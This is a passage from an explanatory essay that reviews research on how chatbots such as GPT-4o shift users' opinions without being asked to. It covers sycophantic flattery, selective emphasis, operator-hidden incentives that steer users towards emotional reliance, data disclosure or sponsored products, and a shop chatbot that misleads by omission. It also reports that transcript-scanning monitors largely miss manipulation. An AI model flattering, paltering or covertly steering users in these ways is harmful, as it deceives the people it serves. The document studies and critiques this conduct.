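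All of these results come from one topic and one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The shifts might disappear or reverse on a topic where the model had no default stance, or where social norms favoured the other side. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so the effects may have faded quickly. Dropout is a smaller concern. About 29% of those who passed the first attention check are missing from the analysis, largely for technical reasons, and the "too far" group was the smallest, with 137 people. The difference in dropout between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). If people who disliked the "too far" model were more likely to leave, its effect would look larger than it was.

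### When the user moves the model

Users can also influence the model. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured influence in both directions with 266 people in the United States and 50 everyday controversies, such as whether high schools should require community service. Each person first rated their agreement with a proposal. GPT-4o then debated it with them in writing for at least ten minutes, starting from the opposite position. A "personalised" version of the model also received a summary of the person's background, personality and opinions. The control group read a statement of the opposing case and could search the web.

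The researchers measured how far each person moved, in either direction, after converting the ratings to a five-point scale:

change = |final rating − initial rating|

People's positions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the control group. The model's position moved more, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one. In the standard group, the average gap between person and model shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71.

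People's opinions shifted by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. That is not a small change, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that opinions barely shifted while the model's output moved substantially towards them. The chatbot did, however, produce little more change than reading the opposing case did. In 51 of the 166 conversations, the person moved towards the model at least as far as the model moved towards them.

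The model's "position" was the final rating it gave when the researchers asked, and it need not reflect anything like a belief. When human raters and a second model judged 50 of its closing arguments, the majority verdict exactly matched GPT-4o's own rating in 66% of cases. Part of the shift may also be unrelated to what users wrote. The model began at one end of the scale, so it could only move towards the user. It may also have followed its assigned role less closely as the conversation went on, as models tend to do with prompted personas. In the control group the model had no conversation, so its position could not drift.

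The instructions also allowed the model to change sides ("may evolve your stance based on compelling points the user raises"). This is reasonable for a debating partner, but it makes the experiment a poor test of how readily GPT-4o gives in by default.

The evidence that personalisation strengthens the effect is weaker still. The personalised model's effect was 0.29 points larger than the standard model's, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

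To see what moved the model, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to label persuasive strategies in users' messages. The model shifted its position after about 40% of emotional appeals. For example, when one person said that selling data on people's every movement felt dystopian, the model's position immediately moved further against letting apps sell it. Personal stories also worked well, although people used them less often. These rates are only suggestive, because a researcher checked 61 of the labels and found 30 wrong. Both people and the model changed position less often as the conversation went on.

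Frantzi and colleagues found a hint of the same influence. They tracked the content of each speaker's turns with a program that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The "too far" model, which seemed least able to defend its position, was also the one whose wording moved closer to the user's in the later turns. Few conversations lasted that long, so the estimate is very uncertain.

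### Why the results differ

The two experiments appear to give conflicting results on whether GPT-4o changes people's minds when nobody tells it to persuade. They differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Frantzi and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's starting position | None, or one assigned at random | Always opposed to the user's |
| Instruction about changing it | Maintain it if tenable | May change it |
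| Control group | Stated their own views | Read the opposing case |
| Measure of opinion change | Direction and size | Size only |
| Topics | 1 | 50 |
| Format | Speech | Text |

The most important difference between the two studies is their control groups. Frantzi and colleagues compared having a conversation with seeing no new arguments, while Jiang and colleagues compared it with reading arguments on paper. If most of a chatbot's influence comes from the arguments it supplies, the first comparison will show an effect and the second very little. This explanation would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion rises with the number of factual claims.

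Measuring only the size of a change also makes an effect harder to detect. If one person moves up a point and another moves down a point for unrelated reasons, their average change is 0, but the average size of their changes is 1. Such noise affects every group and can hide a modest real shift. The standard chatbot's estimated effect was 0.12 points, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.46. The upper end is about 12% of the scale's range, and the largest effect in the feminism experiment was about 10%, so the two results are compatible.

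The instructions about changing position probably explain why one model mostly kept its position and the other didn't. A model that concedes point after point gives the user fewer opposing arguments to consider. Most chatbots have neither instruction, so their behaviour in a disagreement depends on their training and on how persistently the user argues.

### Winning an argument with a chatbot

People partly noticed that the model was moving toward their view. On a nine-point scale of similarity, the gap they perceived closed more with the standard chatbot than in the control group, by about 29% of the scale's range. The measured gap closed by about 44%. On average, they rated both chatbots near the middle of a nine-point scale for being overly agreeable.

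Jiang and colleagues worry that a model that keeps moving towards its user's view could, over longer periods, become an echo chamber for one person. A concession might be especially convincing, because a user who has argued a chatbot out of the opposite view may feel that her reasons have been tested, whereas she might have suspected flattery if it had agreed from the start. But if the model gave way because she told a moving story, or because it had drifted from its assigned role, its concession is very weak evidence that her reasons are good. In the debate about community service, one participant said he had done many hours of it in high school alongside college classes and two sports. The model praised the story and built its reply around it. He rated the reply persuasive and went on to defend his original view.

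## When unrequested persuasion is manipulation, and what limits it

If the accountant takes the job at the start-up and regrets it, she may complain that the chatbot gave her bad advice. To say that it manipulated her is a more serious charge, and it could be true even if the job turns out well. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, follow several philosophers in defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. The argument that ordinary chatbots do this has four premises:

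1. Expressed trust, selective emphasis and personas change what users believe or choose.
2. Users don't notice the influence.
3. It works by some means other than giving good reasons.
4. Users haven't consented to it.

If influence of this kind is manipulation, chatbots manipulate their users. But the premises are not equally plausible for all three behaviours.

### Unnoticed influence

The evidence of influence is strongest for selective emphasis, which probably helps explain why answers to neutral questions about history shifted readers' opinions. Nobody has isolated the effect of expressed trust, and Genç and colleagues' eight charity personas raised similar amounts of money. A sceptic could fairly say that the argument fails at its opening claim for both expressed trust and personas. One reply is that a con artist whose victim sees through him has still tried to manipulate her. That supports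 the weaker conclusion that expressed trust and personas can be manipulative techniques, but it doesn't show that chatbots have manipulated anyone with them.

Influence can also be hidden when users can read every word of a reply. Reddit users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* easily listed the superlatives that annoyed them, but someone can notice a compliment and miss its effect on how she takes the advice that follows. Selective emphasis is harder to see, because a person who reads one summary can't tell what another would have put first. Many people in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment on feminism seem to have missed that the model opposed their view. A persona's tone is obvious, but users may not know that an operator chose it to sell them something.

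Manipulation may not have to be hidden. A man can see that his mother is making him feel guilty about Christmas and still give in. If that counts as manipulation, we can drop the argument's claim about noticing, and more then depends on whether the influence works through good reasons.

### Reasons and consent

In Poungpeth and colleagues' audit, models persuaded most often through logical appeal. Each point in the reply to the accountant was also relevant to her decision. A defender of the chatbot could say that good advice consists of relevant, true points.

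An incomplete set of good reasons can still mislead. A useful test is whether the reply would still influence the accountant in the same direction once she knew what it had left out or played down. If so, the emphasis only saved her time; otherwise, her conclusion depended on her not knowing those things.

Expressed trust can also be a reason. It gave the mother listening to her son's cough an accurate reason to trust her observation, but it gave the tenant who had misread his lease a bad reason to trust his reading. So the premise holds for expressed trust only when that trust is undeserved.

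A cheerful tone is not a reason to take or refuse a job. But every reply has some tone, and a flat one might discourage someone from a sensible job change. It would be strange to call a chatbot manipulative just for being pleasant. Manipulation is a more plausible charge when an operator chooses a persona because it makes people less critical, or when a friendly manner hides whose interests the chatbot serves.

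The accountant can't have consented to a slant she didn't know about, even though she invited some influence by asking for advice and can close the window. She agreed to hear considerations about her job, and probably expected the chatbot to choose them for their importance. Similarly, a tourist who agrees to follow a guide around a city could still object on learning that a shop had paid the guide to stop there. In spontaneous persuasion, the developer may not know about the slant either.

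It is easier to show that users consented to personas and compliments. Someone who sets up a companion app with a warm character has chosen the warmth. The Reddit study found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek affirming replies. But a user who asks for kindness has not agreed to be misled about their own judgement.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Another objection, which applies to all three behaviours, is that manipulation seems to be done on purpose, and a language model may have no purposes.

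Some philosophical accounts of manipulation require an intention. Robert Noggle has argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from standards that the manipulator thinks they should meet. On this view, a salesman who believes his own false claims is not manipulating anyone. A chatbot with no intentions couldn't manipulate either, but a company could manipulate people through it, for example by writing a hidden sales goal into its system prompt. The case of the accountant's chatbot would not count as manipulation, because nobody was trying to get her to leave her job.

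Other accounts define manipulation by how the influence came about. Michael Klenk describes it as careless influence, in which the influencer uses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it reveals good reasons to the other person. Training on thumbs-up ratings fits this description closely, since a compliment can earn a thumbs-up whether or not it is accurate. On this view, the people who chose the reward were careless, so the model's influence can be manipulative even if the model intends nothing.

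Such accounts risk counting too much as manipulation. A catchy tune, for example, influences people without giving reasons, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative. A chatbot's reply differs from a tune because it purports to be advice, so users reasonably treat its contents as reasons. People who accept only the intentional accounts can still say that the chatbot misled the accountant and that the developer should fix it. Both sides can then agree that something went wrong, and their dispute is partly about whether she has been wronged and by whom.

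An experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* tested how far persuasion depends on planning around what the target is thinking. The persuader had to get a target who lacked some of the facts to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Revealing the right facts would win the target over, but revealing all of them would lead the target to a different proposal, so the persuader had to be selective.

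OpenAI's o3 and human participants each tried to persuade a program that responded only to relevant facts. When they had to ask what the program knew and wanted, o3 succeeded 6% of the time and people 29%, with chance estimated at 10%. When they were told this at the start, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. The model seems to have had trouble finding this out for itself. When it had to ask, o3 averaged 4.7 enquiries and 5.3 disclosures per game, while people averaged 6.1 enquiries and 2.5 disclosures.

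But when people played the target, o3 succeeded 51% of the time without being told what they knew or wanted, compared with 34% for human persuaders. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 43 of o3's games in this condition remained after exclusions. Human targets may volunteer information or respond to rhetoric, which the programmed target could not do.

If manipulation requires working out a person's weak spot and planning around it, o3 showed little sign of manipulation but still persuaded people. The researchers caution that its failure with the program could also come from poor memory or trouble with multi-step plans. The experiment does show that a model can change someone's mind without understanding them well. It doesn't show whether models have goals of their own, because the researchers had told o3 to win.

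### Hidden incentives

The case for calling unrequested persuasion manipulation is strongest when an operator secretly wants something from the user. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and the UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on matters like money, health, privacy and relationships, in conversations of five to ten exchanges. In some conversations, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as encouraging emotional reliance on the chatbot, extracting unnecessary personal details or steering people towards sponsored products. In others, it had a prosocial one, such as encouraging people to seek support offline. A control group talked to a model with no hidden incentive.

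People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A positive number in the table means their rating moved in the direction of the incentive.

| Hidden incentive | Generic replies | Replies personalised to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.70 | +10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |

The average shift in the control group was 1.44 points. Personalisation made little difference, but harmful incentives clearly moved people. That effect came from an operator's instructions, so it shows what the model can do for a company with bad motives rather than what it does by default. Individual shifts in the control group also varied widely (standard deviation 22 points), so its small average could be the result of larger movements in opposite directions.

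These results don't show that models are naturally better at harm than at good. Shen and colleagues suggest that people may already have held the prosocial beliefs, which left less room to persuade them. People may also agree more with one of the statements, that AI can provide emotional support, after any pleasant chat with an AI, which would add to the harmful effect and subtract from the prosocial one.

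The study also tested whether software can detect this kind of influence. GPT-4o scored every conversation on nine measures taken from earlier research, including tests for manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Eight had no significant relation to how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, did, but the correlation was only 0.14. A company that scans transcripts for manipulative language could miss the conversations that change people's beliefs most.

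Four models did better when asked to predict the change itself, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. The comparison is not quite fair, because these models were also given each person's starting rating, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise. The older measures can still be useful despite their weak correlations, because an attempt at manipulation can be wrong even if it fails.

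### Three hard cases

A woman with depression writes that she is useless and can't face the week. The chatbot answers, "You got through a week like this in March, and you phoned your sister even though you didn't want to. That took strength." The reply is meant to change how she feels, and she is in no state to examine it closely. But if she has told the chatbot about March, the reply reminds her of evidence that her depression makes her discount. Someone who understood exactly how the reply was meant to work could still welcome it.

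The same warmth could do harm. Telling her "You're the best judge of whether you need your medication" encourages her to rely on her own judgement when depression may be distorting it. Saying "I understand you better than they do" exploits her loneliness to keep her talking. Shen and colleagues list a user's vulnerability, the reversibility of the decision and an imbalance of power among the conditions that can make an otherwise acceptable nudge wrong. All three could apply here, so a compliment that would be harmless to the accountant may harm her.

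In the next case, a father asks whether his daughter should have the measles vaccine. The chatbot's answer begins with how well the vaccine prevents a dangerous disease, then lists a sore arm and fever as common side effects. This order favours vaccination, but it matches the strength of the evidence, and giving the objections equal prominence would serve him worse. If he later read everything known about the vaccine, he would have no reason to feel misled.

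The reply becomes manipulative if the chatbot leaves out a relevant risk because it might put the user off. For example, the usual measles vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, so it is unsuitable for children with severely weakened immune systems. People tend to overestimate rare risks, but a chatbot can tell the user how rare they are instead of omitting them. Shen and colleagues point out that steering someone away from a considered choice can be good for the population and still paternalistic towards that person.

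The last case is a shop's chatbot that makes only true statements. A student asks whether a laptop can run a particular video editing program. The chatbot tells her that the processor is fast and the screen shows colours accurately, but not that the laptop has too little memory for that program. This is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, and the shop can't excuse it by showing that each statement is true.

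A better defence is that shoppers expect shops to praise their goods. That justifies enthusiasm, which the student can discount, but not an evasive answer to a direct question. The defence is also weaker if the chatbot has the persona of a helpful friend, or if she is using a general assistant and doesn't know that the shop is paying for the recommendation. A label such as "I work for this shop" would restore some of her wariness, though she still wouldn't know about the memory.

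### Legal and company rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI manipulation only under narrow conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

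A regulator need not prove that a company set out to distort anyone's behaviour, since an effect is enough, and the Act's introductory text says that nobody need have intended the harm either. It is less clear what "purposefully" requires when a chatbot flatters people because of its training. The harm threshold excludes most of the persuasion described so far. Talking a severely depressed woman out of treatment might meet it, but a slight lean towards one job would hardly do so. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely. EU consumer law fits the laptop case better, because it already prohibits traders from misleading customers by omission.

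The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation as one of four named systemic risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A default slant that reaches hundreds of millions of people affects a large enough population, but it may not be strategic.

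Company rules come closer to covering everyday answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them not to flatter users or always agree with them. Its 2025 versions also tell models not to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, and they count selective emphasis as a form of such steering. This wording would not cover a chatbot that slants its answers without having an agenda, as the accountant's may have done.

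The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also rules out flattery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, which would permit the reminder about March. It calls for balance on contested political questions but plain statements where the evidence is clear, which would permit the answer about vaccination.

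Each document's only rule specifically about personas is that a character must not be a cover for deception or harm. Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, not how they actually behave, and the companies' own even-handedness tests check only part of that intended behavior.

### Instructing the model not to flatter

Operators can add a few lines to a system prompt with almost no effort. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested this on eight versions of Google's Gemini with 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy. Some contained a false claim, some asked for help with something unethical, and others demanded praise for the user's intelligence or abilities. An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

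A simple instruction told the model to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises, even if that seemed less polite. A more elaborate one made it check the user's claims step by step before answering.

| System prompt | All test prompts | Demands for praise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 3.27 |
| Simple instruction | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Step-by-step check | 1.42 | – |

Since 1 is the lowest possible score, the simple instruction removed about

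(3.27 − 1.28) / (3.27 − 1) = 88%

of the measured sycophancy in replies to demands for praise. It did better than the step-by-step check in seven of the eight models. Keough suggests that a long procedure gives a model more room to rationalise its agreement, but the experiment didn't test this.

Of the three behaviours, this instruction most directly addresses expressed trust. In one test without it, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", and the model called the user a visionary and mentioned Leonardo da Vinci. But the users in that test had demanded praise, and the accountant had not, so the instruction may be less effective against unprompted compliments. It may also make a persona less effusive. It doesn't mention selective emphasis, and Giannouris and colleagues' instruction to preserve the weight of every fact is a better remedy for that.

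Keough didn't measure the instruction's drawbacks. Every test prompt was adversarial, so a model that argued with everybody could have scored well. A useful comparison would include people who are right, such as the mother who has noticed a change in her son's cough. There is reason to expect some drawbacks, because people rated the "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini, which had similar instructions, lower on respect and satisfaction. A prompt that puts accuracy above social cohesion could also lead to a cold reply to someone in distress.

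The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The judge was itself a Gemini model, and its severity scores correlated only weakly (0.23) with those of the five human raters, who were Keough, three members of his family and one other person. A second judge, DeepSeek V3, agreed with all of Gemini's pass-or-fail verdicts on the replies it checked from the simple instruction, so judge bias is less likely to explain the whole improvement. But those verdicts recorded only whether a model had refused or challenged a request, and almost 19% of all replies passed while still scoring at least 3 for sycophancy. In one, the model offered to "validate the spirit" of the user's protest before declining to endorse a dubious tax claim.

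### Warning the user

If people resist persuasion once they recognise it, a warning might protect them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 for three rounds about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They instructed the model to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful.

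Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. Others read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. The control group read nothing.

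| Warning | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Opposing-party bias | 0.93 | 23% |
| Opposing-party bias, with Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28% figure has a confidence interval of 16% to 40%. The even-handed notice had no detectable effect, with an estimated difference of 0.03 points from the control group. The margin of error does not rule out a reduction of up to about 17%. Still, general notices like this one, which resemble the disclaimers under many chat windows, are evidently a weak defence.

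People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. The researchers chose the direction of the warning by the reader's party. Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left, but both then talked to the same model with the same instructions. The warning therefore made people more resistant without helping them tell a slanted argument from a sound one, so it did less for their autonomy than the extra arguing may seem to show.

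The warnings also meant that fewer misconceptions were corrected. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned their original view entirely, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. Warned participants also trusted AI a little less and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. Anyone who wanted to discredit accurate information could use the same kind of warning.

Such warnings are mainly relevant to selective emphasis, since they prompt people to look for a slant. They don't identify the missing facts, and they wouldn't make a user suspicious of a compliment or a friendly persona. The experiment also used a model instructed to persuade. A warning could have a different effect in an ordinary answer, where the slant may be slight and the user isn't expecting a debate.

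### Leaving it to users

Users have found their own ways to check chatbots' answers. The Reddit study drew on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, mostly about ChatGPT. Some people watched for stock praise at the start of a reply. Others rephrased a question to see whether the answer changed, compared the answer with other chatbots or books, or presented their own work as someone else's. One founder gave ChatGPT business ideas he knew were bad, and every reply was favorable.

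These methods mostly apply to flattery, including expressed trust. They show that some users can detect flattery, but not how many do, because people who post about sycophancy have already noticed it. Many others may miss it, since Sun and Wang's participants barely noticed whether a chatbot was complimentary.

Rephrasing a question might also expose selective emphasis, if a different fact comes first each time. Asking a second chatbot is less reliable, because models often share a slant. A persona is easy to notice, and users can usually change it by asking, though changing the tone may not change the slant.

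All of this takes time, which is a drawback for people who use a chatbot to save time. The founder's test also worked only because he already knew that his ideas were bad. The accountant could try a similar test with accounting questions, but if the chatbot answered them well, she would still learn little about the quality of its advice on a company she has never worked for.
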